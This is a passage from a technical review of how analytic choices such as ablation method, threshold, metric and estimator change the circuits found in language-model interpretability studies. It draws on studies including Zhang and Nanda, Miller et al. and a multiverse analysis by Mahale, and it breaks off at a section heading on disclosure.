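In the third step, researchers often rank connections by absolute score, which also admits connections that work against the behaviour. *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) reports that this can admit too many of them and make the circuit less faithful. The paper proposes reserving a set share of the circuit for the highest positive scores. It also proposes replacing the usual greedy selection with integer programming, which looks for the best subset of a given size.

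### Six connections near the cut-off

Suppose a small network has six connections with these invented scores. Each score is the fall in logit difference when a researcher replaces that connection's activation.

| Connection | Swapped-in activation | Average activation |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.42 | 0.39 |
| B | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| C | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| E | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| F | 0.08 | 0.11 |

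The researcher keeps every connection that scores at least as high as the threshold.

| Replacement and threshold | Circuit | Jaccard similarity to the first circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped-in, 0.10 | A, B, C, D | 1.00 |
| Swapped-in, 0.12 | A, B | 0.50 |
| Swapped-in, 0.08 | A, B, C, D, E, F | 0.67 |
| Average, 0.10 | A, C, E, F | 0.33 |

Switching between the two ablations changes no score by more than 0.04, but it replaces half of the circuit. Keeping the top four connections instead of using a threshold gives the same two circuits. A top-k rule does help when the scale changes. If another metric halved every score, a threshold of 0.10 would leave only A, while the top four would stay the same.

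The first and last circuits share only connections A and C, but they may work almost equally well. If the effects simply add up, then with swapped-in activations the first circuit carries 0.77 of the total effect of 0.94 (82 per cent) and the last carries 0.70 (74 per cent), because A accounts for much of the effect in both. This is why *Have Faith in Faithfulness* does not treat overlap as a substitute for faithfulness.

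The choices would not change the circuit if the scores fell into two clear groups. For example, if A to D scored 0.30 or more and E and F scored 0.03 under both ablations, any threshold from 0.05 to 0.25 would give the same circuit.

The same threshold can produce different circuits. ACDC, a widely used automatic method, works backwards from the output, testing connections one at a time and dropping any whose removal changes the output by less than the threshold. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) reports that the circuits vary substantially when only the order of the attention heads within each layer changes. Redundancy would explain this, because if either of two heads is sufficient alone, ACDC can drop whichever it tests first, and the other then becomes essential.

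### Altered prompts and metrics

Concern about these settings goes back to *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023). They ran a model on an altered prompt, restored one component's activation from the original prompt, and measured how far this recovered the right answer. They varied the way they altered the prompt, the metric, and whether they restored one layer at a time or several together.

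"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" compares two ways of altering prompts. One adds random noise to the embeddings of the key words. The other swaps those words for similar ones, for example turning "The Eiffel Tower is in" into "The Colosseum is in". On factual prompts in GPT-2 XL, the effect of restoring MLP activations had a clear peak near layer 16 with noise. With swapped words, the peak was between a half and a fifth as high and barely stood out. Meng and colleagues had used noise in 2022 to argue that MLPs in the early-middle layers recall facts at the last token of the subject, such as "Tower".

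The second part of that claim depends on the metric. Zhang and Nanda added up the effects at the last subject token and divided the total by the effects at the middle subject tokens.

| Altered prompt | Probability | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Swapped words | 4.33 | 1.22 |

Meng and colleagues used noise as the ablation and probability as the metric, a combination that favours the last token. If they had kept the noise but measured logit difference, the middle tokens would have scored higher than the last one.

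Zhang and Nanda also tried to recover the circuit in GPT-2 small for indirect object identification (IOI), which Kevin Wang and colleagues found by hand in 2023. IOI is the task of completing sentences like the one about Anna and Tom's keys. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean across heads. With probability as the metric, adding noise and swapping words each detected 6 of the 13 heads in the circuit's main classes, but they had at most four in common, a Jaccard similarity of no more than 0.50. With logit difference, adding noise detected eight and swapping words detected seven.

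Head 11.10, one of the missed heads, shows how metric and threshold interact. It lowers the score of the right answer, so restoring it should give a negative effect. With swapped words, the average effect on probability was 0.003 and the standard deviation was 0.015, which puts the lower cut-off, two standard deviations below the average, at −0.027. Head 11.10 scored −0.022, not low enough to pass the cut-off. The right answer had a probability of only 0.03 in the altered run, so no head could have scored below −0.03. A cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations would have detected this head. Logit difference, which has no such floor, did detect it.

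"Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models" recommends corrupting prompts by swapping words rather than adding noise, and measuring the effect by logit difference. Noise can put a network into states that never occur in normal use. In ordinary sentences from the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the heads that copy the answer give it 58 per cent of their attention. With noise, they give 26 per cent to one of the two names and 21 per cent to the other. Logit difference is also unaffected by a head that raises the logits of all names equally.

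Restoring several layers at once can exaggerate a peak. In the factual task, windows of three, five and ten layers gave peaks 1.40 to 1.75 times as high as the sum of the single-layer effects. A window may perform a computation that no single layer can, so such a peak applies to the window as a whole.

### One circuit with many faithfulness scores

Ablation settings also affect tests of a finished circuit. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in an ablation: the size of the components, whether to cut whole components or single connections, the replacement value, the token positions, whether to destroy the behaviour or restore it, and whether to ablate the circuit or everything else. It compares seven earlier papers and finds that no two made the same six choices.

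They then tested the IOI circuit in different ways. Kevin Wang and colleagues had replaced whole components outside the circuit with average activations, at every token position where the circuit does not use them. This recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Miller and colleagues found that:

- cutting connections instead of whole components gave substantially higher scores
- swapped-in activations gave lower scores than averages, although the difference was significant only for whole components
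- ablating at every token position gave lower scores than respecting the positions in the circuit

Cutting connections at specific positions, the method that most closely matches the circuit's definition, gave a median score well over 100 per cent. A score that high is also a bad sign, because the circuit should reproduce the model's behaviour rather than exceed it.

The term "mean ablation" does not specify how many prompts to average over. *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* reports that the faithfulness score rose as more prompts were averaged, and that the published 87 per cent could be matched only by averaging over about four. The post suggests that a noisy average may push the model towards particular wrong answers, while a good average just removes information. If so, the original choice of how many prompts to average made the circuit look less faithful than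 it was.

A circuit's score also depends on whether researchers average across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's. Suppose that on two prompts the full model has logit differences of 4 and 0.5, and the circuit has 3 and 1. Dividing the averages gives 2/2.25, or 89 per cent, while averaging the two percentages, 75 and 200, gives 138 per cent. Kevin Wang and colleagues used the first formula, and Miller and colleagues got much higher scores with the second.

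Later papers report larger differences between ablation methods. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) builds circuits with swapped-in activations. When the test used averages instead, circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, but one in Llama 3.2 1B still scored 0.92. The paper suggests that a circuit becomes more sensitive to the replacement as the share of ablated connections grows. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), circuits had a small advantage on the group of inputs used to find them. This advantage was significant in every model with swapped-in activations but in none with averages, and with zeros it vanished or, in two models, reversed. The test with averages is not very informative for the larger models, though, because the circuits' common core had almost no accuracy left to compare against.

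### When two ablations answer different questions

Some of these disagreements are not errors, because the methods remove different information. Replacing an activation with one from another prompt removes only what differs between the prompts, whereas zeroing the activation also removes what they share.

Miller and colleagues illustrate how the choice of ablation method can affect whether a connection appears necessary. They use a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known exactly because a compiler wrote its weights. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One connection, from the input to an attention head, is useful only because it supplies each token's position. Positions are the same in every text, so replacing the connection's activation with one from another text changes nothing, and the connection appears unnecessary. Zeroing the activation removes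 the position information and breaks the algorithm.

Conmy and colleagues, who introduced ACDC, treated the circuit needed under zeroing as the correct one. They tested three automatic methods against it, all of which used swapped-in activations or an approximation of them, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues compared the methods with the circuit needed under swapping, and had them all score connections, each recovered it perfectly. The apparent failure came from defining the correct circuit with one kind of ablation and searching for it with another.

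Every IOI prompt calls for a name, so averages over IOI prompts preserve whatever the model uses to decide that a name should come next. The resulting circuit covers only the choice between names. Zeroing removes that decision as well, so the circuit must include it. The choice of texts to average over therefore affects what the circuit must include. A reader of *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* commented that averaging over ordinary web text should work just as well as zeroing for finding a circuit that includes the decision to produce a name, and the authors agreed.

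In a small experiment on Gemma 2 2B, a researcher trained an SAE at layer 12 and found a latent that fires when a word or phrase recurs. To find out which attention head drives it, the researcher ablated that layer's heads one at a time on 2,000 artificial sequences, each containing a repeated token.

| Head | Change in the latent with zeros | Change with average activations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −57% | +7% |
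| 0 | −19% | +4% |
| 6 | −12% | +1% |
| 2 | about 0% | +14% |

Head 3 looks like the source of the latent when head outputs are replaced with zeros. When they are replaced with averages instead, replacing head 3's output does not weaken the latent, and the largest change comes from replacing head 2's output, which strengthens it. The researcher had drafted a write-up of head 3's role before trying the second method.

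The researcher prefers mean ablation to zero ablation because no head outputs exactly zero during training. But the means came from the same artificial sequences, all of which contain a repetition, so they may preserve part of what head 3 contributes every time. If so, both results could be right. Averaging over similar sequences without a repetition would help show whether this is the case. The evidence also covers only one model, one layer and one dictionary width, and includes no test of swapped-in activations. The researcher warns against relying on the sizes of the effects. When head 6 was ablated, a second latent fell by about 30 per cent under both methods, so the choice of method does not always matter.

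*Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) likewise found one conclusion that held across ablation methods. The paper ranks sets of attention heads by how much their removal harms Llama models' performance in low-resource languages, and the same set ranked first whether the heads' outputs were replaced with averages or with zeros. Faithfulness scores varied more with zeros. In the larger model, a comparison set could score high on faithfulness even though removing it did little damage, possibly because zeroing everything else also removed heads that had been interfering.

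### How far the circuits themselves differ

Méloux and colleagues measured how much the discovered circuit changes in GPT-2 small and in the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They used three tasks: IOI, subject–verb agreement, and Greater-Than, in which the model must complete a date range with a later year.

When a connection's score in GPT-2 small was computed exactly, its standard deviation across inputs was typically about half its mean. With edge attribution patching (EAP), which estimates the scores from gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. The EAP scores varied less in absolute terms, but their means were smaller by a larger proportion.

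With a spread of half the mean, the average over 1,000 independent inputs would have a standard error of 0.5/√1,000, or 1.6 per cent of its value, and twice that if the spread equals the mean. This is precise enough to separate A from B in the invented example, but not C from D.

To see how much the circuits vary, Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new datasets from the original inputs with replacement and repeated the discovery on each. Pairs of circuits had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.56, compared with 0.79 when they generated new datasets and 0.80 when they paraphrased the prompts. They also report that the resampled circuits are less faithful, since their outputs differed from the full model's on 44 per cent of inputs, compared with 30 per cent for generated datasets and 15 per cent for paraphrased prompts. Resampling probably doesn't explain this difference, because in the instruction-tuned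 Llama, circuits from the original data have almost the same error rates as the resampled ones on all three tasks. The paraphrasing average also leaves out subject–verb agreement, the task with the highest error rates in the Llama models.

They then kept the data fixed and changed the settings. The table gives the results for the instruction-tuned Llama. Each figure is the Jaccard similarity to the median circuit among the seven for that task, so at least one row in every column is 1.000. "Clean–corrupted" is an estimator that averages the gradient at only two points, the original and the altered input.

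| Estimator, aggregation, replacement | Greater-Than | IOI | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP, sum, swapped-in | 0.417 | 0.286 | 0.536 |
| EAP-IG (activations), sum, swapped-in | 0.098 | 0.125 | 0.531 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), median, swapped-in | 0.086 | 1.000 | 0.840 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, average | 1.000 | 0.182 | 0.960 |
| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, average per position | 0.298 | 1.000 | 0.808 |
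| EAP-IG (inputs), sum, swapped-in | 0.571 | 0.182 | 1.000 |
| Clean–corrupted, sum, swapped-in | 0.419 | 0.071 | 0.577 |

The lowest figures come from very small circuits. On IOI, the score is 0.071 because circuits of six and nine connections share only one. On Greater-Than, it is 0.086 because circuits of 10 and 28 connections share three, though the maximum possible score for circuits of those sizes is 0.36.

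The settings behind the 0.086 differ in both aggregation and replacement. In the published results, changing only the replacement, from averages to swapped-in activations, shrinks the circuit from 28 connections to 16, all of them among the original 28. Most of the disagreement therefore appears when the researchers also change the aggregation from the sum to the median.

On subject–verb agreement, the four settings that use EAP-IG on inputs all score above 0.80, so aggregation and replacement hardly matter with that estimator. The other estimators score between 0.53 and 0.58. In GPT-2 small, nearly every setting gives perfect agreement on the same task, but this is less impressive because most of those circuits have only one connection.

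The Llama circuits for subject–verb agreement are similar across settings, but they give a different answer from the full model on 73 to 76 per cent of inputs. On IOI this error is 69 to 82 per cent, so the low overlap there is mostly between circuits that reproduce the model poorly. All five settings with swapped-in activations have the same IOI error of 69 per cent, although their circuits range from 3 to 12 connections and have little in common. Perhaps the circuits are too small to affect the output much, so the ablated remainder largely determines it. Two settings produced the same six connections, but the error was 69 per cent under one replacement and 82 per cent under the other. The differences between the circuits on Greater-Than are more informative, because six of the seven circuits have an error of only 19 or 20 per cent.

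Méloux and colleagues also added noise to the prompts at strengths from 0.01 to 5. In GPT-2 small, the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its average, at a strength of about 0.2. This may be because weak noise leaves most answers unchanged and strong noise destroys nearly all of them, while the effect of intermediate noise depends on the particular random draw.

Changing many settings at once produces circuits that are not random but have few connections in common. The 330 circuits for Greater-Than in GPT-2 small used only 464 of the model's 32,491 connections, and four of these were present in more than 80 per cent of the circuits, according to the published frequencies. In *CIRCUS* (2026), 2.5 per cent of the connections found in at least one of 25 configurations appeared in all 25, and 73 per cent appeared in fewer than half. Those in all 25 had, on average, about 70 times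 the influence of those in only one, although the rank correlation between a connection's stability and the effect of ablating it was only 0.29. When Mahale varied seven choices together, the median pair of circuits shared 4 per cent of its connections.

Better estimators can remove some of the instability. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, note that EAP-IG gives equal weight to every step between the two inputs, even those in which the activation hardly moves. Suppose an activation rises from 0 to 1 in the first of two steps and then stays there, and the gradient is 2 in the first step and 0 in the second. The true effect is 2, but EAP-IG gives 1 × (2 + 0)/2 = 1. Their method, CEAP, weights each gradient by how far the activation moves in that step and gets 2. CEAP's circuits agreed across samples of 1,000 inputs at least about as well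 as EAP-IG's, and often better.

Wu and colleagues found that a model may use different circuits for different sentence templates. For subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups whose circuits had almost no overlap. A circuit computed from averaged scores therefore depends on the mix of templates in the dataset, whichever estimator is used. Méloux and colleagues found high overlap between circuits for paraphrased prompts, but this does not contradict the result, because they compared circuits averaged over whole datasets, while Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual inputs.

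### Extreme scores from small denominators

On single prompts, faithfulness can take absurd values. For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found several in the tens of thousands of per cent, and they object that a circuit which is faithful only on average may be balancing very high scores against very low ones. Wu and colleagues reply that extreme values usually come from the definition of the metric. They write Q for the change in the output measure between the altered and the original prompt:

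faithfulness = Q(circuit) / Q(model), and unfaithfulness = |1 − faithfulness|.

On two invented inputs, the circuit's Q differs from the model's by 0.20. On the first, Q is 0.80 for the model and 0.60 for the circuit, so the unfaithfulness is 0.25. On the second, Q is 0.01 for the model and 0.21 for the circuit, so the unfaithfulness is 20.

In one of their real cases, unfaithfulness was 0.267 with 31 connections and rose to about 80 with a larger circuit. Over many inputs in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, they found that the most extreme values occurred when Q was near zero in the full model, while the plain gap between circuit and model tended to grow with Q. The extremes persisted when they found a separate circuit for each input, so averaging over inputs was not the main cause.

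A small denominator is only part of their explanation. When a model responds strongly to an input, its most important connections contribute much more than usual, while the minor ones contribute about the same. When the response is weak, the minor connections therefore make up a larger share of the total, and a circuit of fixed size captures less of the behaviour.

The reply is convincing for single inputs, but it does not account for all of Miller and colleagues' findings. A few tiny denominators barely affect a median over prompts or a ratio of two averages, so they cannot explain why those scores change when connections are cut instead of components. They also do not affect the overlap between circuits.

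The choice of threshold can also cause poor faithfulness. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports faithfulness of 3.48 for one circuit in Pythia-70M and 0.07 for another in Gemma, where 1 is ideal. Lowering the threshold moved faithfulness towards 1 slowly and unevenly, so a result at a single threshold can be unusually good or bad.

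*Query Circuits* (2025) proposes a more stable metric for single prompts. On one multiple-choice question, the model scored −0.04 on the original prompt and −0.16 on the altered one, while the circuit scored 0.10. Ordinary faithfulness is 2.15 for this question and −1.57 for another, and the new metric is 0 for both. The published values fit a formula that divides the gap between circuit and model by the denominator used in ordinary faithfulness, subtracts the result from 1 and replaces negative values with 0. If that is the formula, it prevents extreme scores but still penalizes small errors heavily when altering the prompt changes the model's score only slightly. Both circuits got 0, although the first missed the model's score by 0.14 and the second by 1.09.

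## How the choices combine in one circuit analysis

Most of the circuit studies described so far changed one or two settings at a time. But a researcher has to choose every setting to get a circuit, and two researchers may well differ on several. In August 2026, Mahale varied seven choices together and measured how often the conclusion changed, using a method psychologists had developed for the same problem.

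### Multiverse analysis and the specification curve

*Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis* (Steegen et al., 2016) introduced multiverse analysis, in which researchers report the results of all defensible specifications. This shows readers how fragile a finding is and which choices it depends on.

Their example is a study by Durante and colleagues, which reported that fertility affects religiosity differently in single women and in women with partners (p = 0.012). Steegen et al. identified five choices that could reasonably have been made differently, such as which days of the menstrual cycle count as fertile and whether a woman who is dating one partner counts as single. The options combine into 5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180 specifications, but 60 of these are inconsistent because they combine two ways of calculating cycle length. Only 7 of the other 120 gave a significant result.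 If there were no effect, about 5 per cent, or six, would be significant on average.

Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson (2020), in *Specification curve analysis*, plot the results of all specifications in order of size and mark the options that produced each result below it. Readers can see from the plot whether all the low results come from one option. They also test all the specifications jointly for significance. When they applied the method to three published findings, one was robust, one was weak and one was not robust at all. FORRT's open-science glossary entry *Specification Curve Analysis* distinguishes the method from multiverse analysis by its plot and its use of statistical inference.

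Both methods depend on the list of options. Simonsohn and colleagues accept only specifications that are theoretically justified, statistically valid and not redundant. Applying these criteria takes a lot of judgement, because researchers' choices are often defensible but, as Short et al. (2026) point out in *Multicurious*, rarely rest on strong theory.

### From 15,840 specifications to nine statements

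Mahale's motive is regulatory. The EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation that includes a description of the system's general logic. A circuit could supply part of that description, but it would be of little use if another competent analyst with the same model and software would have filed an incompatible one.

The study uses GPT-2 small and the indirect object identification (IOI) task, in which the model must choose the correct name from two. Mahale took every option from a published implementation.

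| Analytic choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Discovery objective, the quantity used to score connections | 7 (6 ran) |
| Ablation | 7 |
| Type of altered prompt | 4 |
| Metric for judging the circuit | 4 |
| Threshold on that metric | 3 |
| Prompt variant | 2 |
| Random seed, which determines the sample of prompts | 5 |

Two of the seven ablations do not use altered prompts, so there are 5 × 4 + 2 = 22 combinations of ablation and altered prompt. With six objectives, two prompt variants and five seeds, that makes 6 × 22 × 2 × 5 = 1,320 searches. Each search has 4 × 3 = 12 combinations of metric and threshold, which gives 15,840 specifications. The pre-registered plan had 18,480 because it included a seventh objective, but that objective crashed every time due to a fault in the software library. Mahale did not repair the fault because the library was part of what the study was testing.

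The metric and threshold determine how many connections the circuit keeps, from 10 to 10,000 of the model's 32,491. In 8,279 specifications, no circuit met the threshold. The other 7,561 specifications produced 3,218 distinct circuits.

A fixed program then turns each circuit into one of nine statements, based on which layers dominate it (early, middle or late) and how large it is (sparse, moderate or distributed). One circuit might become "late layers, sparse", for example. The program does not use a language model, because variation in the model's wording would be impossible to separate from variation in the circuits. Mahale also tested a coarser version that leaves out the size, a finer one that adds the most important part of the prompt, and separate statements for a person affected by the system's decision.

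### How often two specifications disagree

Mahale measures disagreement by the flip rate, the probability that two different specifications lead to different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)).

N is the number of specifications, and n_c is the number that lead to statement c. Suppose that ten specifications split 5, 3 and 2 among three statements. If we count each pair in both orders, 5 × 4 + 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 28 of the 10 × 9 = 90 pairs agree, so F = 1 − 28/90 = 0.69. More than two thirds of the pairs disagree, even though half of the specifications lead to the same statement.

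In the main analysis, 73.2 per cent of pairs of specifications led to different statements. With nine possible statements, this flip rate cannot go much above 89 per cent, the rate if the specifications were split evenly among them. The specifications were distributed as follows.

| | Sparse | Moderate | Distributed | Any size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early layers | 6.3% | 0.5% | 41.1% | 47.9% |
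| Middle layers | 3.6% | 3.7% | 1.2% | 8.5% |
| Late layers | 28.5% | 8.7% | 6.5% | 43.6% |

The two most common statements, "early layers, distributed" and "late layers, sparse", contradict each other. The circuits behind the statements also overlap little, with a median pairwise Jaccard similarity of 0.04. But the average is 0.14, about 45 times what random circuits of typical size would have.

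Mahale proposes that regulators treat evidence as fit to file at tolerance α if the most common statement accounts for at least 1 − α of the specifications. The loosest tolerance in the study, 20 per cent, would require 80 per cent, but the most common statement accounted for only 41 per cent. Even for the simplest statement for an affected person, which can take only two values, the more common value accounted for only 73 per cent. Other ways of drawing the size categories made little difference to this result, giving flip rates between 70 and 77 per cent.

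Mahale calls 73.2 per cent a lower bound because the library lacks some defensible options, such as optimal ablation. But adding options can also lower the flip rate. If ten more specifications in the small example all gave the most common statement, the split would become 15, 3 and 2, and F would fall from 0.69 to 0.43. Similarly, under the filing rule, a provider could raise the share of a favoured statement by listing many similar options that lead to it.

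### Fixing one choice at a time

If one choice caused most of the disagreement, a standard could prescribe a setting for it. Mahale therefore calculated the flip rate among pairs with the same setting for a given choice.

| Choice held fixed | Pairs that still disagree |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Metric | 59.4% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Type of altered prompt | 70.9% |
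| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Seed | 73.1% |

Fixing the metric reduces the disagreement most. Fixing the seed changes almost nothing, so the disagreement has little to do with which prompts were sampled.

The four metrics had very different discard rates, which makes the figure for the metric harder to interpret. Comprehensiveness measures the damage from ablating the circuit, and sufficiency measures how well the circuit works alone.

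| Metric | Specifications with a circuit, of 3,960 | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 3,947 | 0.3% |
| KL divergence | 1,467 | 63.0% |
| Logit difference | 1,270 | 67.9% |
| Sufficiency | 877 | 77.9% |

Overall, Mahale discarded 52.3 per cent of the specifications, and comprehensiveness accounts for more than half of those that remain. Because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of specifications, about 77 per cent of the pairs with the same metric are pairs of comprehensiveness results, so the 59.4 per cent is mostly a finding about comprehensiveness. A regulator who prescribed logit difference might get a much higher or lower rate.

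Fixing one choice at a time can also understate how much a standard would reduce disagreement. The combination of ablation and altered prompt explains 79 per cent of the variance in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), but fixing only one of the two lets the other vary, so it removes little disagreement. A sensible standard would prescribe both, which could help considerably more than the table suggests.

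The grid may also compare answers to different questions. Saraceno and Calcagnì (2026), in *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis*, require all specifications in a multiverse to target the same quantity, or at least comparable ones. Otherwise, results may differ because the question changed. Tests of comprehensiveness look for the connections the model cannot do without, while tests of sufficiency look for connections that are enough on their own. The two sets can legitimately differ, and so can the circuits needed when activations are zeroed and when they are replaced with other activations. The flip rate is therefore a weaker measure of how unreliable circuit discovery is. This is less of a problem for Mahale's regulatory argument, because a provider could file either set as the circuit for the task.

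### How circuit size affects the pooled figures

Circuit size varied a thousandfold, and it is part of the statement. To find out how much disagreement came from size, Mahale removed size from the statement and compared only circuits with the same number of connections. The flip rate fell to 27.1 per cent (95 per cent interval 25.5 to 28.6), still above the 20 per cent that the study had set in advance as its criterion for instability.

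The next table compares the flip rate at some of the ten sizes with the flip rate for random circuits that have the same number of connections. The statement still includes size.

| Connections | Specifications | Discovered circuits | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2,492 | 45.4% | 73.3% |
| 20 | 489 | 33.8% | 66.2% |
| 200 | 199 | 51.2% | 63.7% |
| 500 | 236 | 42.6% | 14.2% |
| 2,000 | 312 | 57.1% | 0% |
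| 10,000 | 2,067 | 0% | 0% |

All the circuits with 5,000 or 10,000 connections lead to the same statement, which the published counts imply is "early layers, distributed". Pairs of these circuits, which therefore never differ, make up about 40 per cent of the same-size pairs. The 27.1 per cent disagreement for all same-size pairs thus understates the disagreement among circuits with 2,000 connections or fewer, which is about 45 per cent.

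However, the large circuits, those with 5,000 or more connections, exaggerate the conflict between early and late layers. Without them, the split is 68 per cent late, 19 per cent early and 13 per cent middle. Most of the "early layers" statements therefore come from these large circuits and may have little to do with the task. A circuit with 10,000 connections contains 31 per cent of the network, and early components have more outgoing connections than late ones because every later layer can read their output. A researcher who wanted a compact explanation would not accept such a circuit. Even without the large circuits, the 68 per cent late share would fail the filing rule at a 20 per cent tolerance.

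Holding size fixed also reverses the comparison with random circuits. At fixed size, the flip rate is 27.5 per cent for discovered circuits and 42.3 per cent for random ones. When all sizes are pooled, random circuits look more stable than discovered ones, with a flip rate of 67.7 per cent, because random circuits with 1,000 or more connections touch every attention head and MLP and can produce only one statement. Mahale concludes that discovered circuits carry real information. The table supports this for circuits of up to 200 connections, but the test is uninformative for larger ones, since random circuits of that size agree almost automatically.

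The study is a single-author preprint covering one task in one small model. But its published counts reproduce the main flip rates, and Mahale committed the analysis plan before the main run. Mahale has pre-registered a replication on Pythia-160M, a model from a different family, with 924 searches and three seeds instead of five. Mahale had not run it when the preprint appeared in August 2026, and no results seem to have come out since.

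### Different circuits with the same mechanism

Circuits with few connections in common may still carry out the same computation. If so, the low overlap would exaggerate how much the explanations differ. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* provides evidence for this from a copying task. The model sees a sequence of random words, then some distractors, then the start of the sequence again, and must produce the word that came next the first time.

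The paper divides words into four bands from rare to common and adds a mixed condition. It uses ACDC to find three circuits for each condition in each of five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, 75 circuits in total. In the largest model, circuits for different bands had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.37, and the circuits for rare words were larger. A researcher could easily conclude that the model copies rare and common words by different mechanisms.

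To test this, the paper starts from the connections found in all five conditions and adds those found for only one band. In the largest model, this raised accuracy by 0.756 on that band and by 0.733 on the others. Adding the same number of random connections raised it by only 0.010. So the connections that seemed specific to one band help almost as much on the others. Swapping activations between bands just before the answer gives a similar result. In models with at least 160 million parameters, the output followed the swapped-in activation at least 94 per cent of the time.

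The paper also checks that its tests can detect real differences, using small transformers trained to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. In these models, the circuits differ in both structure and function. For the word bands, it concludes that ACDC picks somewhat arbitrarily from a set of interchangeable circuits.

Whether a study keeps whole components or single connections also affects how faithful these circuits appear. Many studies keep every outgoing connection of a component if the circuit includes at least one of them. Doing this for the connections found in all five conditions raised accuracy by 0.22 to 0.85 compared with keeping only those connections.

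Mahale answers the objection by checking whether pairs of circuits get the same prompts right. They agreed on 60.3 per cent of prompts, but circuits that are right equally often will agree on many prompts by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa was 0.015, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that about 59.7 per cent agreement would be expected by chance. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not functionally interchangeable and that the objection therefore fails.

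The reply only partly succeeds. The smallest circuits were about 51 per cent accurate, little better than guessing between two names, and a third of the specifications produced circuits with only 10 connections. If such circuits barely perform the task, they get prompts right largely by luck, and we should expect a low kappa. The objection concerns circuits that do perform the task. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* first tested whether its circuits did, and in the models with at least 160 million parameters, each circuit recovered at least 80 per cent of the full model's accuracy.

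The search method may be part of the problem. Mahale used methods from the EAP family, which can select connections that do not join up. In the larger models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, circuits found with one of these methods, EAP-IG, recovered only 2 to 15 per cent of the full model's accuracy, while ACDC circuits of the same size recovered 79 to 99 per cent.

Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for Mahale's largest circuits, which were right about 95 per cent of the time. But two circuits can share the same main mechanism and still make different mistakes, for example if they omit different minor connections that matter on different prompts. If each circuit gets 950 of 1,000 prompts right and their errors are unrelated, they will agree on about 905 prompts and have a kappa of 0.

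The circuits in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* may well have a low kappa too. In the models with at least 160 million parameters, the circuits averaged about 86 to 96 per cent accuracy, so two circuits with unrelated errors would agree on roughly 77 to 91 per cent of examples. The paper reports 78 to 93 per cent agreement, only slightly more. Its case for a single mechanism therefore depends on the tests with added connections and swapped activations, which kappa cannot replace.

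None of this shows that Mahale's circuits share a mechanism. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* mainly varied the input words, and its circuits overlapped far more than Mahale's. To find out, someone would have to repeat the tests on the specifications whose circuits perform the task. Even if those circuits passed, one filing would still list early layers and another late layers. The mistake would then be using a circuit to say where in the model a behaviour takes place.

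### When several explanations are correct

There may be no single correct circuit. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if unlimited data would determine it uniquely. For example, if a researcher can observe only the sum of two numbers, no amount of data will show what each number is. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether the explanations that mechanistic interpretability seeks are identifiable by the field's own criteria.

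One study examined networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. One of these networks computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A search for circuits that reproduce the network's behaviour found 85 that do so without error. A second search started from possible algorithms, looked for them in the network, and found 159 perfect mappings. Two true-or-false inputs have only four combinations, so no further input could rule out any of the 85 circuits.

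*All Circuits Lead to Rome* offers evidence that the same holds for language models, which a toy network alone does not prove. Its search method penalises overlap with other circuits and finds structurally distinct circuits for a single task that are all faithful, sparse and complete.

Non-identifiability differs from ordinary sampling error. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux and colleagues write a discovered circuit as

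C = A({Ŝ(e)}, Λ),

where Ŝ(e) is the estimated importance of connection e, A is the selection procedure and Λ stands for its settings, such as the threshold. More inputs make the estimates Ŝ(e) more precise, but they do not determine A or Λ. This fits Mahale's finding that the sample of prompts hardly matters while the metric matters a great deal.

Mahale assumes non-identifiability, but the flip rate does not measure it. The 85 XOR circuits all meet one standard perfectly, whereas Mahale's circuits meet different standards and some barely perform the task. To estimate how much disagreement comes from non-identifiability, a researcher would need to keep only the circuits that pass the same strict test of faithfulness under the same ablation. If those circuits still pointed to different layers, more data would not settle which was right. The researcher would have to choose and justify a further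 criterion, such as preferring the smallest circuit.

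## How to sweep and report analytic choices

Preferring the smallest circuit that passes a strict test is another analytic choice. Readers can judge it only if they know what else the researcher tried and what the results were. Researchers can disclose this in every study. Sweeping the defensible settings takes computing time and is unnecessary for some claims.

### What to disclose for each choice

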